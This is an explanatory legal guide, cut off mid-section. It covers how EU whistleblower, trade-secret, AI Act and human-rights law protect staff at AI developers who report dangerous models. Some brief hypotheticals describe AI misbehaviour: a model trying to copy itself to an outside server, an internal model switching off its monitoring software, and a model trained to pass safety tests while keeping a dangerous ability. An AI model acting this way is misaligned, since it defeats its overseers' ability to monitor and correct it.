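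**External reports.** Each state must designate authorities to receive reports. The authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the engineer asks them not to or doing so could expose her identity. They must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If an authority lacks the power to deal with the breach, it must pass the report securely to one that can, and tell her it has done so. Under Article 6(4), reporting to an EU body such as the AI Office brings the same protection as reporting to a national authority, if the breach is within the Directive's scope.

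Article 16(4) allows the authority to use or disclose trade secrets only as far as proper follow-up requires. For example, it could show the evaluation to a technical expert checking the engineer's claim, but it could not pass the scoring method to a rival developer. Journalists are not bound by this duty, so giving a confidential document to an authority is easier to justify than giving it to a journalist.

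Both kinds of channel must keep her identity confidential, including details from which someone could work it out. She should still be careful with documents, because a copy of an evaluation that only four people had access to may identify her to the company. She can report anonymously and keep her protection if someone later identifies her, but each state decides whether its authorities must follow up anonymous reports.

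### Going public

Article 15 protects a public disclosure only in limited circumstances. Under recital 45, giving information to the media, an elected politician, a trade union or a civil society organisation counts as making it public. An engineer who emails the evaluation to an AI safety charity should therefore assume that she has to satisfy Article 15, even if the charity never publishes it.

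She can go public if she has already reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time. Closing the case can count as appropriate action if the breach was clearly minor. She can also report internally, but an internal report alone is not enough. The model is due for release in six weeks, so the authority's feedback, which would take three months or more, would come too late.

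She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The Directive gives emergencies and the risk of irreversible damage as examples, and recital 80 adds harm to a person's physical integrity. A model that can disable hospital systems could plausibly meet this test, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot recall them once they are downloaded, whereas it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Her argument is weaker if the regulator has already received her report and can stop the release in time.

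She can also go public directly if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. The Directive mentions cases where someone may destroy evidence or where the authority may be colluding with the company. The problem must arise from "the particular circumstances of the case", so showing that an authority is generally slow will probably not be enough.

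The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office* summarises research by Ralf Kölbel of LMU Munich, who found that the German office received 2,212 reports in its first 18 months and forwarded 342 cases to other authorities. It referred 108 to prosecutors, and none had led to a prosecution or sanction by the end of 2024, partly because investigations take time. An engineer who wanted to bypass the office would do better to show that nobody there could assess her report before the release.

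Some countries protect people who speak directly to the press under separate freedom of expression rules. Article 15 does not restrict those.

### How much to reveal

The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing each trade secret was necessary to reveal the breach. The test is her reasonable belief at the time, so the company cannot defeat her merely by showing afterwards that less would have been enough. But recital 91 withholds protection from "superfluous information" that she had no such grounds for disclosing. The consequences depend on what she hands over:

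- **A summary** is the safest starting point. It can state that the managers told the regulator one thing and the test showed another, give the dates, and identify the documents that prove it. It need not explain how the attacks worked.
- **The evaluation report** may be necessary because the regulator has to compare it with what the managers said. She should send the results and test conditions first. If the regulator needs the scoring method to check the results, she can send that as well. Details of customers or unrelated models should come out.
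- **Model weights** are very hard to justify. They do not show what the managers told the regulator, and a regulator that wants to test the model can ask the company for access. Even if she suspected that the company had released a different model from the one it tested, she could offer a checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, without handing over the model.

Sending the summary first and further documents on request helps the engineer, because if an investigator asks in writing for the scoring method, that request is good evidence that the engineer reasonably thought disclosing it was necessary. But waiting for a request may be a mistake if evidence is about to disappear.

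A public disclosure usually calls for less detail. Readers can understand that the company misled a regulator without seeing the prompts that make the model attack a hospital, and publishing those prompts could create the danger she wants to prevent.

Article 21(3) protects her from liability for acquiring the documents unless the acquisition was itself a "self-standing" criminal offence, such as hacking. According to recital 92, this protection applies even if she copied files in breach of her contract or read a colleague's emails, as long as she committed no such offence.

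### Burden of proof and contracts

If the company sues the engineer for disclosing a trade secret, recital 97 puts the burden on the company to prove that she did not meet the Directive's conditions. This is an advantage over Article 5(b), which leaves the burden to national law. But Article 21(7) itself does not mention the burden of proof, so a court might place it on her if the national statute does not mention it either.

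A different rule applies if she sues the company for retaliation. Under Article 21(5), once she proves that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the company was retaliating. The company then has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) criticises that phrase as ambiguous, because an employer might satisfy it by finding another reason for dismissal.

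*Landmark Whistleblower Case Shows the Unfolding Potential of EU Whistleblowing Directive*, published by the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, reports that the former head of the Czech railway authority won against the government because of the reversed burden of proof. Irish workers have had much less success. Of the 115 retaliation claims that Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission heard in 2025 and 2026, only two succeeded, according to *The Penalisation Paradox* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The count leaves out dismissal claims, and many other claims settle before a hearing, so it probably understates how often workers get something. Still, it suggests that an engineer should not rely on the reversed burden alone, and should also keep the acknowledgement of her report and a record of how the company treated her before and after it.

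Article 24 prevents any agreement, company policy or condition of employment from waiving or limiting these rights. A departing researcher who signs a lifelong confidentiality agreement to keep her shares can still make a protected report. The law firm ADVANT Beiten warns that in Germany a standard confidentiality clause that ignores whistleblowers' rights may be entirely void, because German courts do not narrow unfair standard terms to make them lawful. Even if the clause is void, the Trade Secrets Act would still restrict what the researcher can publish.

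### Classified and privileged information

Article 3(3) of the Whistleblower Directive preserves laws that protect classified information, and Article 3(2) preserves each state's responsibility for national security. The protection from liability in Article 21(2) is expressly subject to both. Classified information here means information that the law requires people to protect for security reasons, so a developer cannot make an evaluation classified by marking it "confidential".

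Suppose a security agency gave the developer a classified list of weaknesses in hospital networks, and the engineer used it in her test. She can report that her managers deceived the regulator, but she should leave out the list and any results that would reveal it. A defence to the trade-secret claim would not stop a prosecution for disclosing classified information. If the test result itself is classified, she needs to find out who has clearance to receive it.

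Some member states exclude more than the Directive allows. The European Commission found problems with the security exclusions in about half of member states. Some exclude all classified or security-related information, even when it concerns a breach in an area the Directive covers, and a few exclude whole groups of people, such as intelligence or military staff.

Confidential communications between a lawyer and client also stay protected. If the company's outside lawyers warned in a memo that its statement to the regulator was false, the engineer should not attach the memo. It is less clear whether states may extend this exclusion to other legal professions. Belgium's constitutional court asked the EU's Court of Justice about this in a case brought by company lawyers, tax advisers and others (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk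 Hof (Belgium)*, 2025). The case was still pending when *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence* (Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans) reviewed the Court's rulings. Until the Court answers, the engineer should take advice before using a memo from the company's in-house lawyers.

### Which defence to test first

| | Article 21(7), Whistleblower Directive | Article 5(b), Trade Secrets Directive |
|---|---|---|
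| **Subject matter** | A breach of EU law in a listed area, including one that is very likely to occur | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
| **Motive** | Irrelevant | She must act to protect the general public interest, though national laws differ |
| **Recipient** | The employer's channel, a competent authority or an EU body; the public only under Article 15 | Anyone |
| **Necessity** | She needs reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure necessary to reveal the breach | No express requirement, but recital 20 expects a direct link to the wrongdoing |
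| **Result** | The disclosure is lawful and she has no liability of any kind for it | The court dismisses the trade-secret claim, but contract claims and dismissal remain possible |

An employee who is still deciding what to do should test Article 21(7) first, because meeting its conditions also protects her job and defeats a contract claim. Once a company has sued over a trade secret, the court can consider the two defences in either order, since either is enough to defeat that claim. Article 5(b) is the only one of the two left in these situations:

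- The company's conduct is dangerous or dishonest, but it breaches no EU law in a listed area and national law has not extended the list.
- The employee went public without meeting Article 15.
- She learned the secret outside work.
- She disclosed more than she could reasonably have thought necessary. Article 5(b) may still cover the extra material if it is directly relevant to the wrongdoing.
- National law fails to give her the protection that Article 21(7) requires, and the court cannot interpret it so that it does.

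The Commission found that a large majority of member states protect reports on more subjects than the Whistleblower Directive requires, and several cover all serious breaches of national law that may harm the public interest. Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful where national law allows it, so a report under one of these wider laws can be lawful even if it reveals a trade secret.

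### National laws and court rulings

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Directive, and only three met the deadline. The Court of Justice ruled against Poland in April 2024. In March 2025 it fined Germany, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Estonia and Luxembourg millions of euros for their delays, as Courthouse News reported.

For an engineer facing a trade-secret claim, faults in the national laws matter more than the delays. In its July 2024 review, the Commission found these problems:

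- Most states restricted the immunity in Article 21(7), for example by leaving out public disclosures, certain kinds of lawsuit or people who help the whistleblower.
- Several failed to make the disclosure of trade secrets lawful as Article 21(7) requires.
- Several required employees to report internally first or allowed direct reports to an authority only in certain circumstances.
- Several added conditions to the protection from liability, such as good faith, and a few appeared to take motive into account.
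- Roughly half got the rule on acquiring information wrong, mostly by dropping the word "self-standing". An employee could then lose her immunity for an offence that she committed only to obtain the evidence.

The review compared the wording of the laws with the Directive and did not examine how they work in practice. For most of these faults, it also did not name the states concerned, so an employee has to check her own country's statute. If the statute requires an internal report first, the safest course is to make one before going to the authority, unless that would put the evidence or her job at risk. A court may be able to interpret the statute so that the requirement does not apply, but relying on that would risk her career.

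By April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over these findings, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). It did intervene when Slovakia passed a law to replace its whistleblower protection office. Refresher's *Európska komisia začala konanie proti Slovensku* reports that the Commission opened proceedings after Slovakia's constitutional court had suspended the law, and the government later abandoned the plan.

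The Commission is also evaluating the Directive. Article 27 required a report by 17 December 2025, but the public consultation ran from January to April 2026. Nowers and Terracol fear that businesses will use the evaluation to get the rules weakened, for instance so that only companies with 250 or more workers need internal reporting channels. Many smaller AI developers would then be exempt. Nowers and Terracol want the Commission to enforce the existing text instead.

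The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted find the Directive's scope too narrow. It warns that limiting protection to certain areas of EU law may create legal uncertainty and discourage reporting. This is a problem for AI staff, who may recognise a danger long before they can tell which law it breaches.

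The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the conditions for protection. Its judgments against the six states concerned late transposition. In *Himov*, a national court asked about the conditions, including what "reasonable grounds" and "no appropriate action" mean and whether a person must report both internally and externally before going public. The Court found the request manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information, as Abazi and colleagues explain. The question in *Čurilla* was whether national authorities must be allowed to take part in a whistleblower's court case. The Court closed *Čurilla* in November 2025 without answering, because the authority had withdrawn its application to take part.

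## Deciding whether an AI risk counts as a breach of EU law

The Whistleblower Directive protects the hospital-software engineer only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that she is reporting a breach of an EU law it covers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has been one of those laws. But the Act does not forbid a company from building a dangerous model, so she has to connect the danger to a duty that the company has broken or is very likely to break.

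### Article 87 and its start date

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to the reporting of infringements of the Act and the protection of people who report them. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

Until then, the Commission's position was that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no protection from retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. The Commission's position fits the text better, because the Directive covers only the product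 safety laws listed in its annex, and Article 87 would have added little if the AI Act had been among them. The disagreement still matters to anyone whose employer punished them for reporting a breach in, say, June 2026.

Protection seems to depend on the date of the report rather than the date of the breach. If a company hid a serious incident in March 2026, an engineer who reports it now should be able to rely on Article 87.

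The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act but left Article 87, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 unchanged. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

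National law may be a bigger obstacle. The AI Act is a regulation, so Article 87 applies without transposition, but the protection it refers to comes from a directive and works through national statutes. The AI Act did not amend the Directive's annex, as the EU's consolidated text shows, so a national statute that copies the annex will not mention the Act unless parliament has added it. In a 2025 guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch noted that member states had yet to add the Act, and it is unclear how many have done so since. In a country that has not, an employee can ask the court to interpret the statute in line with Article 87. She may also be protected if the statute covers reports of any serious breach of law, as some do.

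### Duties an employee may see broken

Article 53 applies to nearly all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be one. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

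Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, whatever the size of the model.

| Duty | Facts an employee could report | Secret information involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** (Article 53) | The published training summary leaves out a large collection of private forum posts | The list of training sources |
| **Evaluation** (Article 55) | Managers stopped the hacking tests when early results looked bad and recorded only the passes | The test results and scoring method |
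| **Risk mitigation** (Article 55) | The model gives usable help with making a pathogen, and the company switched off the filter for large customers | The evaluation and the filter settings |
| **Serious incidents** (Article 55) | A hospital told the company that the model's dosage advice had seriously harmed a patient, and the company did not tell the AI Office | The incident log and the customer's name |
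| **Cybersecurity** (Article 55) | Any contractor can copy the model weights, and managers have refused to fix this | The access logs and security audit |
| **Prohibited practices** (Article 5) | An image generator reliably undresses photographs of real people, and the company has added no working safeguard | The test prompts and failure rates |

The ban in the last row took effect on 2 December 2026, together with a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (law firm Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The ban does not cover every image generator that someone might misuse. If the company did not intend the system to make such images, the employee has to show that they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and that the safeguards are inadequate. Her failure-rate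 data would be good evidence of both.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only where there is actual harm, such as a death, serious injury or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, under the amended definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and a security team stops it, the company probably does not have to report the attempt as a serious incident. The log entry may still help to show that the company has not properly assessed the risk of losing control of the model.

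An employee should also check the model's release date. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Missing documentation for one of these models may not yet be a breach.

Lying to the AI Office can itself be a breach. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and test models, and it can fine a provider that gives it inaccurate answers. If the hospital-software engineer's managers told the Office, in reply to a formal request, that the model could not attack hospitals, she can report the false answer without proving that the model is too dangerous to release. If they told a national regulator instead, whether the false answer is a breach depends on the law that regulator enforces.

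### Dangers that break no rule

The engineer may have a breach to report even if her managers have told no lies. Her model can attack hospital systems, and cyber offence is one of the systemic risks that Article 55 requires the company to mitigate. Releasing the model with no safeguards would probably break that duty. If the company has added safeguards that she thinks are too weak, her case is harder, because Article 55 leaves the company some choice of methods. She would need evidence that the safeguards fail, such as a test in which simply rewording a request gets past them.

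Other dangers fall outside the Act's current duties. Suppose a small company sells software that controls the pressure in a city's water pipes, and an engineer finds that it sometimes fails to respond to a burst. The software may well be high-risk, but the safety requirements for such systems do not apply until December 2027. It is also not a general-purpose model, so Articles 53 and 55 do not apply. The engineer would have to find a breach of another law, or rely on a national whistleblower law with a wider scope.

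The Whistleblower Directive covers more than strictly illegal conduct. Under Article 5(1)(ii), a breach includes conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules it covers, which Koivula and Koch describe as covering the spirit of the law. For example, a developer could train its model to behave well on the exact questions in a safety test while leaving the dangerous ability intact. The developer could then say it had evaluated the model, but it would have defeated the purpose of the evaluation.

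The Directive refers to the purpose of "the rules", so an employee needs to identify a rule that the company is getting around. She might argue that releasing any dangerous model defeats the AI Act's purpose, since Article 1 aims at a high level of protection for health and safety. This reading looks too broad, because it would use the Act's general aims to create a duty that the legislature left out or postponed.

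If she cannot identify such a rule, she may have to rely instead on Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, which also covers misconduct.

### Models used only inside the company

AI developers often use their best models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. For example, a developer in Munich might use an unreleased model to write code for its successor. If a test shows that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and managers decide not to investigate, this can breach the AI Act only if the Act applies to a model that no customer has used.

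Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act often applies to AI systems that a company deploys internally. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Munich developer's coding tool is such a system.

However, the duties in Article 55 concern models rather than systems, and the Act applies to general-purpose models only once the provider has placed them on the market. Pistillo relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that writes and runs code needs software around it, so most internal models that do useful work would meet this condition. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing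 a model on the market.

The company has good arguments too. In ordinary language, a product that is only used inside the company has not been placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself says that the duties should not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected.

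That last passage may decide the Munich case. If the developer's next commercial model depends on code that the internal model writes, the engineer can argue that the work is essential for providing a product. The company will answer that its programmers could have written the code themselves. The company's position would be stronger if the internal model only summarised staff meeting minutes.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether whistleblower protection extends to risks that arise solely from internal use. The text does leave this open, but Pistillo's reading is plausible enough to give an employee reasonable grounds for believing that the Act applies. She should then keep the Directive's protection even if a court later decides that the Act does not apply, although the court would have to accept that her grounds were reasonable.

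Her position is stronger if the company plans to release the model. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025, interprets the duty to manage systemic risks as covering the model's whole life, including development before release. She can therefore report that the company is skipping work it needs to do before release.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model and its output are used. A model that only staff in California use, and whose output never leaves the United States, is outside the Act. Pistillo suggests the Act could apply if the company's European staff used research the model had produced.

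### Safety policies and the Code of Practice

Many developers publish safety policies that commit them to certain tests before release. The AI Act does not make these promises binding in themselves, so an engineer who reports only that her company broke its own policy may not have reported a breach of EU law.

She should explain what the broken promise means for the company's legal duties. Suppose the policy requires an outside expert to repeat every test for biological risks, and managers cancel a repeat test to meet a deadline. If the company has no other reliable evidence about the risk, she can say that it has failed to assess a systemic risk as Article 55 requires. If managers instead give the repeat test to an equally thorough internal team, the company has broken its policy but probably not the law.

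The Code of Practice has a stronger link to the Act, because providers may rely on it to show that they meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that do not sign can comply in other ways. The European Union confirmed in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A provider can therefore depart from the Code without breaching the Act, or follow it and still be in breach.

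A departure from the Code is still useful evidence against a company that has signed it. Under the Code, signatories should go ahead with developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If managers release a model after their own assessment found the risks unacceptable, the company will struggle to explain how it complied with Article 55 in some other way. The engineer should cite both the measure in the Code and the article of the Act behind it.

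### Research and military work

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The word "sole" in Article 2(6) makes it difficult for a developer to argue that everything its internal models do is research if the same models also answer customer emails or write code for products on sale. It is less clear whether using a model only to help design better commercial models counts as scientific research, and Pistillo considers this exclusion the most complicated. On his reading, Article 2(8) covers work before the company starts using the model internally, but not that use.

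The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. The hospital-software engineer's managers plan to release the model in six weeks and have planned no safeguards, so she can report the coming breach despite the exclusion for testing. A researcher who finds the same ability in an early prototype that nobody intends to release has a much weaker case.

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. If a developer adapts its model to select targets for an army, an employee cannot report that system's failures as breaches of the Act. The exclusion does not cover the developer's civilian products. It also refers only to systems, so selling a version to the army should not free the developer from its Article 55 duties for the general-purpose model it sells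 to other customers. An employee who works on both versions has to keep military details out of her report, because the Directive does not override laws on classified information.

### Breaches of other EU laws

The AI Act leaves data protection, consumer and product safety law in place, and the Whistleblower Directive covered breaches in these areas before August 2026. They can help where the AI Act does not apply:

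- **Data protection** law applies whether or not a company releases its model. If the Munich developer trained its internal model on patients' records without a lawful basis, an employee can report this without settling whether the AI Act covers internal use. The secret information would be the source and contents of the training data.
- **Product safety** law may apply where a company builds a model into something it sells, such as a toy or a medical device. An engineer could report that a talking toy tells children to put batteries in their mouths, and include the unpublished test transcripts.
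- **Consumer protection** law restricts misleading advertising. If a company tells the public that outside experts approve every model but has stopped using them, its broken safety policy may become a reportable breach after all.
- **Network and information security** law requires some companies to report cyberattacks. An employee of a cloud provider could report that managers concealed one, using the secret incident log.

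None of these laws deals with dangerous capabilities as such, so they do little to help an engineer whose only evidence is that an unreleased model is good at hacking. If the same facts breach two laws, a whistleblower should name both, since a national whistleblower statute is more likely to mention data protection than it is to mention the AI Act.

### Reporting to the AI Office

In November 2025, the AI Office opened its whistleblower tool to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. People outside the EU, including UK staff, can also use the tool, but AIWI warns that using it does not give them EU protection from retaliation.

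The engineer can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. She can follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving her name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The separate complaint tool is open to everyone but requires a name and contact details.

Pingen reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, so the engineer should put the release date at the top of her report. Even then, the Office may start slowly. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the provider before it uses its formal powers.

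The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and usually also supervises systems that a provider builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. A report about a chatbot that a developer sells and has built on its own model should go to the Office, but if a separate company builds that model into a medical device, a report about the device should go to a national authority.

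The Whistleblower Directive defines external reporting as reporting to a competent national authority, so a report through the tool is not strictly an external report. Article 6(4) still gives the engineer the same protection.

The distinction could matter if the Office does nothing about a report. The Directive's deadlines and confidentiality rules bind national authorities, while the Office has adopted similar standards voluntarily. An employee may go public if an external report brings no appropriate action in time, but the Directive is unclear on whether an unanswered report to an EU body counts. Given Article 6(4), it should count, but a company could dispute this.

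Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels. They wrote before the tool existed, and a national office may not understand a technical report about a frontier model. For a breach of Article 55, the engineer could send the full evidence to the AI Office and a short summary to the national authority. That would start the Directive's deadlines without disclosing the trade secret to a second recipient.

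The tool also accepts reports that the Directive may not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about any activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee with evidence of a danger that breaks no law can therefore use the tool, but the Office's willingness to read her report does not give her legal protection. Anonymity is her main safeguard until she has taken advice.

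### What the authorities may do with a secret

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to secure the data they hold against theft. They may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore warn hospitals about a dangerous model, but it should not publish the prompts that make an attack work.

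Despite Article 78, the company may see some of what the engineer sent. Under rules that the Omnibus added for AI systems, a company facing a decision by the Office can ask to see the case file. It has no right to see confidential information, but the Office may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. AIWI says that three staff members receive all reports and that the Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the tool's policies but says it cannot verify how they work in practice. The engineer should tell the Office which details could reveal her identity, such as a file name or the time of a test she ran alone.

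## Applying the European human rights test

An employee whose disclosure is not covered by any of the statutes can still rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to impart information. A state may restrict that freedom to protect confidences or a company's rights, but only by law and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". A court applying Article 10 therefore has to decide whether a penalty for the disclosure is proportionate. The same test applies whether the employer has sued the employee, dismissed her or had her prosecuted.

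### How Article 10 reaches national courts

The Convention belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and binds every EU member state and the UK. An employee can bring a case to its court in Strasbourg only against a state, and only after using up her appeals in the national courts. This can take many years. Raphaël Halet, whose case is described below, gave documents to a journalist in 2012 and won in 2023. For an engineer, persuading a national judge is therefore the better aim.

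In the EU, Article 11 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees freedom of expression, and Article 52(3) requires at least as much protection as the Convention gives. Article 5(a) of the Trade Secrets Directive excuses disclosures made in exercising this right, so a judge hearing a trade-secret claim can apply the Strasbourg test. In some countries, people can also rely on the Convention directly. Luxembourg's Court of Appeal applied the Convention to Halet after finding that neither of the country's whistleblower provisions covered him.

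In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to take rulings of the European Court of Human Rights into account, interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention where possible, and respect Convention rights in their own decisions. English courts therefore consider proportionality when a company sues for breach of confidence. In *R v Shayler*, however, the House of Lords refused to read a public interest defence into the Official Secrets Act 1989.

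### The six criteria

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights first set out how to judge a whistleblower's case. Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He leaked two letters to the press. Abazi and colleagues say the letters showed that a senior politician had pressed the office to drop a case against police officers. The office dismissed him. The Court found unanimously that the dismissal violated Article 10 and awarded him €10,000 in damages. The office later dismissed him again, and in 2018 the Court found a second violation.

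The Court's registry explains the criteria, as later cases have refined them, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a guide last updated in February 2026:

- **Other channels.** Employees should normally report internally first and go public only as a last resort. They may go outside at once if the internal channel is unreliable, if they are likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business.
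- **Public interest in the information.** Public curiosity is not enough. The court considers what the information reveals and which interests the duty of secrecy protects.
- **Authenticity.** The employee must check the information as far as she can. If she does, she keeps her protection even if it turns out to be wrong. A doctor in Liechtenstein who accused a colleague of euthanasia without checking properly lost his case, although he had acted in good faith.
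- **Good faith.** The court looks for personal gain, a grievance or another hidden motive. A British prison officer who sold information to a journalist lost.
- **Harm.** The court weighs the damage that the disclosure does against the public interest in it.
- **Severity of the penalty.** Dismissal without notice is the heaviest sanction in employment law. The court also considers whether a penalty would frighten other employees into silence.

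The court weighs all the criteria together, and none ranks above the others. This makes Article 10 less certain than the Whistleblower Directive, under which neither motive nor harm to the employer counts against someone who meets the conditions. But Article 10 is not limited to breaches of listed EU laws.

The whistleblower criteria protect people who learn things through their work that few others know and who owe their employer a duty of discretion. Formal status does not matter, so a contractor who tests models can qualify as well as an employee.

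### A nurse's complaint about her employer

Guja worked for the state, but most AI staff work for companies. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that states must also protect free expression between private parties. A state fails in that duty if its labour courts uphold an unjustified dismissal by a company.

Brigitte Heinisch was a nurse in a Berlin care home run by the company Vivantes. Between January 2003 and October 2004, she and her colleagues repeatedly told managers that there were too few staff to care for patients properly. Her lawyer then warned the company that she might file a criminal complaint, and in December 2004 he filed one, alleging aggravated fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case. After a leaflet mentioning the complaint reached the home, Vivantes dismissed her without notice. A German appeal court upheld the dismissal, partly because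 she had never raised the fraud allegation internally.

The Strasbourg court disagreed. Heinisch had already told her managers the facts, and it did not matter that her lawyer's complaint was the first to call them fraud. Health inspectors had found serious shortcomings in 2002 and 2003, so her allegations had a factual basis even though the prosecutors dropped the case. She may have wanted better working conditions for herself, but this did not show bad faith, and she had gone to the prosecutors before distributing any leaflets. The complaint damaged the company's reputation, but the public interest in the care of vulnerable patients outweighed that damage, and the company had imposed the heaviest sanction available.

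*Heinisch* helps an AI engineer who has described a danger to her managers without knowing which law it breaks. It is a weaker precedent on harm to the employer, because the state of Berlin owned most of Vivantes and the Court relied on a public owner's own interest in an open debate about failings. A privately owned AI developer could argue that its commercial interests deserve more weight.

### Halet and the LuxLeaks documents

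In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied the criteria to an employee of a fully private company. Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC, which negotiated advance tax agreements with the Luxembourg authorities for multinational companies. A former PwC auditor had already given a journalist thousands of pages about these agreements. After seeing a television programme based on those pages in May 2012, Halet offered the journalist more documents. He handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters by saving them as drafts in an email account and giving the journalist the password.

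The journalist used some of the documents in a second programme in 2013. The following year, a consortium of journalists published all 16 online as part of "LuxLeaks", along with the auditor's much larger collection. PwC dismissed Halet and agreed to limit its damages claim to a symbolic one euro, but obtained the right to register a €10 million mortgage over his property.

A Luxembourg court gave Halet a nine-month suspended sentence and a €1,000 fine in 2016. In 2017 the Court of Appeal removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. It found that the tax returns were not PwC's own commercial secrets, but convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. It accepted that he had acted in good faith, that the documents were genuine and that going to the media was his only realistic option. He lost because the court thought the documents added nothing "essential,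 new and previously unknown" to the debate, so the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest in disclosing them.

Luxembourg's highest court ruled in the auditor's favour that whistleblower protection has to cover taking documents as well as passing them on, since it would otherwise be ineffective. The Court of Appeal then acquitted him of the charges over the tax documents.

Halet also lost at first in Strasbourg, where a chamber of seven judges ruled against him in 2021. According to Abazi and colleagues, two judges dissented, arguing that the Court should have taken more account of the Whistleblower Directive's more protective approach. The case then went to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the Court's most important cases.

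In February 2023 the Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 10 by 12 votes to five. It thought the Luxembourg court had weighed both sides wrongly:

- **The public interest was greater.** A debate can continue after the first revelations, and authorities sometimes act only after several warnings. Most people cannot follow a complicated tax agreement, but any taxpayer can understand a tax return, especially one from a well-known company.
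- **The harm was wider.** The Luxembourg court had counted only the damage to PwC, and had not worked out how serious it was. It should also have considered PwC's clients, the public interest in preventing theft and the importance of professional secrecy.

The Grand Chamber then weighed the interests itself. PwC's reputation had suffered, but there was no evidence of lasting damage, and the firm's turnover had grown after a difficult year. The judges concluded that the public interest outweighed the combined harm. They also found the conviction disproportionate despite the small fine, because Halet had already lost his job and a conviction could deter other whistleblowers. The Court ordered Luxembourg to pay him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

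### Information about lawful conduct

The tax arrangements that Halet exposed were legal in Luxembourg. The Grand Chamber said that Article 10 can protect three grades of information, with the public interest in disclosure decreasing from the first to the last:

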